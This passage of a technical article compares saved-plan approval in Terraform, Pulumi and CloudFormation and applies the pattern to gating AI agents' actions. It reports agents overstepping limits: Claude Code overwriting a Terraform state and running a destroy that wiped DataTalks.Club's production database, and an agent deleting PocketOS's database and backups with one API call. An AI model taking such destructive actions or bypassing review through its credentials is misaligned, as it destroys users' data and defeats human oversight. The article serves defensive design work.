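| An unknown value | Any value, or none | Allowed |

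Pulumi requires options such as timeouts and deletion protection to match the preview exactly. It rejects the update if an engineer gives the web server more time to start, even though the server would be identical, or if somebody removes the protection from a database.

Some programs fail even though nobody has changed anything. Pulumi's *Update plans* describes programs that create resources inside a function called `apply` (unrelated to Terraform's apply), which runs only once a certain value is known. If the value is unknown during the preview, the function doesn't run and the plan has no entry for its resources, so Pulumi reports an error when the update tries to create them. Pulumi recommends splitting the stack so that one stack finishes and passes known values to the next.

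Pulumi compares each resource with the plan as the program reaches it and stops at the first discrepancy, so an update can be left partly applied. For example, Pulumi may already have replaced the web server when it finds that the DNS record doesn't match the plan. By contrast, Terraform's stale-plan check and CloudFormation's status check both run before anything changes.

The plan also limits only the operations that Pulumi performs on resources. It doesn't cover other code that a program can run, including direct calls to Amazon's API.

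Pulumi's manual for version 3.261.0 still marks `--plan` as experimental, although users no longer need to set an environment variable to turn on update plans. The feature has existed since at least November 2022, the date of the sample plan in Pulumi's documentation. The original announcement recommended update plans only for "non-critical, non-production scenarios" during the preview period. Pulumi doesn't intend to withdraw the feature, though the file format may change.

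In the same version, `pulumi up` has an experimental `--strict` option that makes a plan during the preview and limits the update to that plan. Terraform's interactive apply does something similar by default, since it carries out the plan the user has just approved.

### The alarm and the firewall rule in Pulumi

Whether the new alarm causes a problem depends on which version of the program the pipeline runs:

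- If it runs the 10:00 version, the alarm is in Pulumi's recorded state but not in the program. Pulumi would have to delete the alarm, which the plan doesn't allow, so it reports an error.
- If it runs a newer version that includes the alarm, the update succeeds. The plan has no entry for the alarm, but the 3.45 code accepts such a resource as long as nothing about it changes.

The colleague's approval can therefore survive the unrelated change, but only if the pipeline runs a newer program than the one behind the preview.

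By default, Pulumi doesn't detect the administrator's edit to the firewall rule. Pulumi's *Detecting and reconciling drift* explains that outside changes enter the recorded state only through a refresh, which the user has to request. Without a refresh, the recorded rule still matches the program, so Pulumi doesn't change the real rule.

With `pulumi up --refresh --plan=plan.json`, Pulumi would read the restricted rule and find that the program calls for reopening it. The plan has no change for that rule, so Pulumi should stop with an error. A safer option is to run `pulumi refresh --preview-only --expect-no-changes` just before the update, which fails if there is any drift, before Pulumi has changed anything.

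### The three designs side by side

| | CloudFormation change set | Pulumi update plan | Terraform saved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | The template, its parameters and the list of changes, on Amazon's servers | The expected steps and values, but not the program | The changes, configuration and state |
| What is recomputed at execution | AWS says only that it updates the stack from the stored inputs | All changes, by running the program again | The change to each resource, once its unknown values are known |
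| What invalidates the approval | Another update to the stack | A change that the plan doesn't allow | A different serial or lineage |
| Whether drift is seen | Only by the drift-aware kind, when the user creates the change set | Only if the user requests a refresh | When planning, by default, but not during the apply |

### Rejecting a changed base or changed actions

Terraform and CloudFormation check the *base*, the recorded version that the changes started from, while Pulumi checks the actions. This choice affects how often a tool rejects a harmless change and how often it accepts one that someone should have reviewed again.

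Checking the base causes many needless rejections in a busy stack. With two other updates per eight-hour day, as before, about 71% of approved changes will be out of date after a five-hour review. If nine in ten of those updates don't affect the approved change, only about 12% of approved changes will have had a relevant update during the review. The check would therefore needlessly reject roughly 60% of all approved changes. Pulumi could accept most of these if the pipeline runs an up-to-date program.

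However, Pulumi can miss relevant changes that a base check would catch, because an update plan records a property's new value but not its old one. Suppose the old web server starts failing at noon, and another engineer uses Pulumi to point the DNS record to a backup server. At 15:00 the pipeline runs the 10:00 version of the program, which points the record to the new web server. The plan allows an update of that record to an unknown address, so Pulumi overwrites the noon change without an error. Terraform or CloudFormation would have stopped if the noon change had been made through the same tool.

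Pulumi's rules also allow a team to use an approval more than once. For example, if Pulumi replaces the web server but lacks permission to change the DNS record, the engineer can fix the permission and run the same plan again. The server now needs no change, and the plan allows this even though it listed a replacement. The plan also still includes the DNS update. With Terraform or CloudFormation, the team would need a new preview and probably a new approval while the site was down.

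But an old plan can repeat a change that the team has since reversed. Suppose the new image turns out to be faulty and the team goes back to `ami-1111`. If somebody accidentally reran the old pipeline job a week later, with the old program and plan, Pulumi would install the faulty image again. To prevent this, the job would need its own expiry date or a record that it had already run.

Neither kind of check catches the administrator's edit unless the tool also reads the real objects at execution. As with Terraform, a pipeline can refresh, make a second preview and compare it with the approved one. In Pulumi, the comparison would have to ignore the random endings of new names and take the old values from the preview's detailed output, because the plan file doesn't contain them.

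For the web server, Pulumi's check is probably good enough, and it avoids many repeated reviews. For a database, checking the base is safer because the rejection comes before the tool deletes anything.

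## Using the saved-plan pattern to approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line or a vendor's API. Some agents already run Terraform. The website's engineer could ask one to install the new disk image, and the agent would edit the configuration, run `terraform plan` and, if nothing stopped it, run `terraform apply` a few seconds later. A colleague who wants to read the plan before the agent applies it needs a way to make the agent wait.

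### The loss of the DataTalks.Club database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata, and in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was adding a second project to the site's Terraform configuration, against the agent's advice. He had just moved to a new laptop, and the Terraform state was still on the old one.

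| Step | State the agent had | Changes listed | Who approved | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First apply | None | About 100 new resources, where Grigorev expected five or six | Nobody, because he had turned off permission prompts | `terraform apply`, which he stopped partway |
| Clean-up | A new state | Duplicates that the agent had identified | Grigorev, who told it to leave production alone | Deletions with Amazon's command-line tool |
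| Destroy | The production state | Neither account mentions anyone reading a list | Grigorev, who thought it covered only the duplicates | `terraform destroy` with automatic approval |

The state changed between the last two steps. Grigorev copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked it over the current state file without his noticing. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the remaining duplicates, and he agreed. Amazon's support staff found a database snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

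A saved plan would probably have prevented the first mistake. Grigorev noticed that 100 resources was far too many, but the apply was already running. If the agent had been able to save a plan but not apply it, he would have had time to reject it. The stale-plan check would not have helped, because the state was empty both when the agent planned and when it applied.

If the agent had saved a destroy plan before unpacking the archive, Terraform would have rejected the plan because the production state had a different lineage. But the agent suggested the destroy command after unpacking the archive. A plan saved at that point would have matched the state and passed the check, so only someone reading the plan could have stopped it.

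Grigorev might have missed the problem even if he had read the plan. The duplicates and the production resources came from the same configuration, so the plan would have listed either under the same names. The best clue would have been that the plan was longer than expected, since the agent had already deleted many of the duplicates. The plan also wouldn't have listed the database's automated backups, which Amazon deleted along with the database. Gruntwork, a company that sells infrastructure tools, explains that the delete request allowed this.

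Grigorev has since added two protections that work even if nobody reads the plan carefully. A Terraform setting makes any plan fail if it would destroy the database, and Amazon's deletion protection blocks requests to delete the database, even from other tools. He also now reads each plan and runs the Terraform commands himself.

A saved plan covers only changes made through Terraform. In the clean-up step, the agent had credentials for Amazon, so it could delete resources without using Terraform. In another loss in 2026, there was no plan that anyone could have reviewed. An agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, with a single API call, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

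### Products that let agents plan and people apply

HashiCorp's Terraform MCP server connects agents to HCP Terraform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* for version 1, an agent can by default start a run that only plans, or one that plans and then applies "if approved". It gets the tool for approving a run, and the options for approving runs automatically and for destroying everything, only if whoever installs the server sets `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS` to `true`.

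With the default settings, the agent could start a run for the website's new disk image. HCP Terraform would make the plan and then pause until a user with permission to apply runs confirmed or discarded it, according to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*. No other run can start in the workspace during the pause, according to HashiCorp's *UI and VCS-driven run workflow*. This keeps other runs from making the plan stale, but it also blocks the team's other runs in that workspace until someone confirms or discards the agent's plan.

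A run skips the pause if the workspace applies plans automatically and the user who started the run has permission to apply. The MCP server uses an API token, so an agent with an administrator's token would have that permission. The server also lets agents update workspace settings by default. The team should therefore give the agent a token that can start plans but can't apply them or change settings. HCP Terraform then enforces these limits regardless of which tools the agent has.

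None of this restricts an agent that can also run commands on the engineer's laptop. A Scalr guide recommends letting Claude Code make plans but denying it `apply`, `destroy`, `-auto-approve`, `-lock=false` and every command that edits the state. That list would have stopped the destroy step at DataTalks.Club, but not the swap of the state file, because the agent replaced the file by unpacking an archive, without running a Terraform command.

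Pulumi's agent, Neo, has three approval modes, which Pulumi's *Neo's permissions model* sets out:

| Mode | Neo needs approval before |
|---|---|
| Review | Previewing, updating and opening a pull request |
| Balanced | Updating |
| Auto | Nothing |

A separate read-only setting stops Neo from deploying. Neo can still preview changes and open a pull request, and if it reaches an operation it can't perform, it reports what it would have done. Combined with a pipeline that deploys only approved changes, the setting clearly separates planning from applying. However, it covers only Pulumi's service. If the user can open credentials for an Amazon account, Neo can use them too, and Pulumi warns that read-only mode doesn't technically prevent this.

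Neo also has a Plan Mode, in which the user and the agent agree on a written plan before work starts. Neo then carries out the plan using everything it learned while planning, which Pulumi presents as an advantage. This gives an approver less assurance than a saved plan, because the agent that wrote the text also decides what it means.

### Proposals for a separate executor

Several research papers from 2025 and 2026 propose that agents submit their actions for approval before anything runs, and some have a separate program execute those actions. *Osprey* (2025) describes a framework for agents that help operate particle accelerators. The framework produces a complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

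Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, add the other half. In their main example, an agent wants to merge a change into a company's code:

1. The agent submits the change, and the system collects the evidence that the reviewer will need.
2. The reviewer approves. The system records the decision in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards, with a hash of the approved change and the version of the rules in force.
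3. A separate program, the *commit adapter*, compares the record with the change that is about to go through.
4. If they match, the adapter merges the change. It alone holds the credential for merging.

The last step addresses the problem at DataTalks.Club, where the agent could bypass Terraform. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that the company has kept the credential away from the agent. They acknowledge that popular coding agents can often access the user's own credentials.

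Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design only on recorded and artificial data. They rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, and the hashes matched wherever the original data had them. They also ran the plan checker on artificial plans, and it rejected those with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of approval or an uncovered path. These tests show that the records can be built and checked, but not how often the system would stop a bad action at a real company or how much work it would create.

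Other proposals differ mainly in what the executor checks. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, which turns an approval into a signed, single-use permission. If somebody approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the permission becomes invalid. The paper's experiments on independent approval used task descriptions written by people, so they don't show whether a company could produce such descriptions for every task. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes an executor for cloud infrastructure that checks the real objects for drift just before it acts, which Terraform doesn't do when it applies a saved plan.

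### Two tasks for testing the pattern

The saved plan works in Terraform when the actions can be listed in advance, the target has a version number, the executor doesn't reinterpret the request, and Terraform enforces the values it predicted. Two other tasks show how far these conditions hold outside Terraform.

The first is a *database migration*, a change to a database's structure. A shop that sells only in Germany has 1,204 customers, who typed their country as free text. An agent proposes to replace this with a two-letter code:

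```
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN country_code char(2);
UPDATE customers SET country_code = 'DE'
  WHERE country IN ('Germany', 'Deutschland');
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN country;
```

Such tasks need some form of approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists among the company's past incidents an agent that attempted migrations against a production database.

The other task is to answer a customer who complains that a parcel hasn't arrived. The agent drafts an email saying that the shop has refunded €40. As with the website, the agent prepares each task at 10:00, a colleague approves it at 14:00, and the executor acts at 15:00.

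### Listing the actions in advance

Both tasks meet this condition well. The migration consists of three statements, and the agent can list all three before running any. The list may still not show every effect, because a database can contain *triggers*, which are code it runs automatically when somebody changes a table. A reviewer has to look for these separately, as with the scripts that Terraform runs on a new server.

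The email is even easier to review because the colleague sees the recipient and the full text, with no values marked "known after apply". The refund is a separate action but has to be on the same list. Otherwise the colleague might approve a message about a payment that nobody has made.

A product also has to require approval before sending the email. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems. Its Review mode requires approval for infrastructure operations but not for sending emails, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*. Customers can add an approval rule for individual tools.

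### Finding a version number

Many teams number the versions of their database's structure, so the executor can refuse the migration if another one has run since 10:00. The customer records are harder to cover because they change with every new customer. A single version number for the whole database would make almost every plan stale before anyone had read it.

A conversation with a customer has no version number, but the executor can record the identifier of the latest message. If the customer then writes that the parcel has arrived, the identifier changes and the executor rejects the approved reply. If the customer phones the shop instead, the identifier stays the same and the executor misses the change, just as Terraform's stale-plan check misses an edit made in Amazon's web console.

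In Terraform, an approval normally works only once because applying the plan raises the state's serial number. Sending an email doesn't necessarily change any such number, so the executor has to keep its own record that it has used the approval, as EffectMatch does. Otherwise, a retry could send the same message twice.

The version number must also come from the system, not the agent. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested agents on 16 kinds of operation, including changes to a database's structure. After each agent proposed an action, another program changed the data before the action took place. When the check used the version number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. When it used the number the system had recorded as the model read the data, none did.

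Most of the errors came from Phi-4-mini, one of the three models. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different number from the one it had been given. Larger models may copy more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

### Executing without reinterpretation

A database runs the three statements as written, and a mail server sends the text it receives, so the condition holds if the executor takes the statements or text directly from the approved file. It fails if the agent asks for approval and then does the work itself. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that works this way. After the user approves the plan, the agent carries it out with full access to its tools, and it can have the plan revised if a test fails or the scope changes.

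The pattern also fails if the approved text is too vague. "Send the customer a friendly message about the refund" leaves the wording to whoever carries it out, and they might promise something the shop doesn't offer.

The audit in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that some software for building agents runs exactly what the person approved, while other software runs whatever is in storage when the agent resumes. In several cases, an approval could also take effect twice if somebody restored an earlier version of the agent's saved progress. A saved Terraform plan can likewise be applied twice if somebody restores an old state file.

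### Enforcing the predicted values

A preview of the migration at 10:00 shows that the `UPDATE` will give all 1,204 customers a code. At noon a new customer enters "GERMANY" as their country, which the `UPDATE` doesn't match. If the migration ran at 15:00, that customer would get no code, and the last statement would delete the only record of their country.

The executor can prevent this better than Terraform could. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can run all three statements as one *transaction*, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Before the last statement, the executor counts the customers without a code. If there are any, it cancels the transaction, which leaves the table unchanged. No new customer can be added between the count and the deletion, because the first statement locks the table until the transaction ends. But the shop can't use the table in the meantime,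 which matters if the table has millions of rows.

Prisma, which makes database software, enforces a simpler rule in version 8. When a change would destroy data, its update command asks for confirmation if a person is present. Otherwise, it refuses to make the change and returns a machine-readable error.

For the email, the executor can compare the recipient and the amount with the approved ones just before sending, and stop if they differ. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes this check on the outgoing requests of agents that use web pages, where a page could replace the recipient after the user has clicked "Approve".

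A sent email can't be undone, so all the checks have to come before it. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding back outside effects like this until the whole task has passed its checks. In the example, the executor would make the refund, confirm that it had succeeded, and only then release the email. The customer might get the explanation an hour after the money, but that is better than getting an explanation and no money.

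### When later steps depend on earlier results

The most serious objection is that for many tasks, an agent can't list its actions in advance. An agent investigating why a website is slow decides what to look at next based on what it has just found. If it had to submit a complete list first, the list would be either useless or full of guesses.

One option is to let the agent investigate without approval. Neo reads the state of the infrastructure without asking, and Pulumi explains that prompts for every small lookup would tire users out. The agent then submits a list of actions only for the repair, once it knows what it wants to change. This works if reading is harmless, but the agent may come across customer data or passwords.

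Another option is to let a fixed program handle the dependent steps. The website's DNS record needs an address that doesn't exist at 10:00, but the colleague can approve the rule that supplies it. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) compared early agents that managed cloud systems in four ways, including Terraform and a web console. The Terraform agent did best at updating a virtual machine because it had to change only one attribute, and Terraform then deleted and recreated the machine. The trial was small, but it suggests that a good tool can turn a chain of decisions into one change that a person can review.

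If neither reply fits, the team can split the task into stages and approve each one after the previous one has finished. A three-stage repair then needs three reviews, probably while the site is down. A team may reasonably let the agent act without approval on systems the team can rebuild, and use staged approval for the rest.

### When the target has no version number

Some targets have no version number, and others have one that changes too often to be useful. The usual solution is to check only the facts that matter to the action. For example, before sending the refund email, the executor would check that the order is still undelivered and the customer hasn't written again, and would ignore any other changes in the shop's records.

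Zheng and colleagues measured the difference on a PostgreSQL database. They tried three checks against 1,600 harmless changes each:

| Check just before the action | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 80% |
| Do the required facts still hold? | 0% |

All three checks blocked every dangerous change in the main test. The exact percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so a company shouldn't expect the same ones. Terraform's serial lies between the first two checks, because it rises with any change to the workspace's state but not with changes outside it.

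Checking a list of required facts can miss dangers that nobody put on the list. Zheng and colleagues added five such dangers, and all five got past the check. A version number can catch a change that nobody thought of, as long as the change touches the same record. For a migration that deletes data, using both checks is probably worth some needless rejections.

The timing of the check also matters. In the same tests, a program that checked the facts and then made the change in a separate step was unsafe in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as a program that checked nothing. This is a worst case, because the tests deliberately made the other change between the two steps. A mail server can't check the facts and send the message in a single step, so an executor can shorten the gap between them but can't eliminate it.

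### When reviewers approve long plans unread

Approval is worth little if the approver doesn't read the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, but Anthropic also says that people stop paying close attention over time. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans run in a mode where a classifier judges the actions instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

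A saved plan replaces many small approval prompts with one larger decision, which may get more attention. At DataTalks.Club, the number of resources alone alarmed Grigorev. But an agent can produce long plans much faster than people can read them, and a team that receives thirty a day will start to skim them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose reducing the number of reviews by reusing earlier decisions. Their system removes unimportant differences such as formatting, then reuses a decision only if the new case exactly matches an old one. It writes a new approval record each time it does so. If no cases match, a person reviews every case and the method saves no work.

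AI can also help people read plans. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* promotes the server as a way for assistants to explain a plan in plain language. This is useful for a plan with forty updates, but the explanation, like pasted plan text, may not match the saved plan file. An agent that misunderstood the task when making the plan may repeat the mistake in its explanation.

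A plain script is more reliable for the few most important facts. It can read the list of actions, put every deletion at the top, and continue only after a person has confirmed each one by name. For the migration, the colleague would first see that the plan deletes the `country` column and its 1,204 values.
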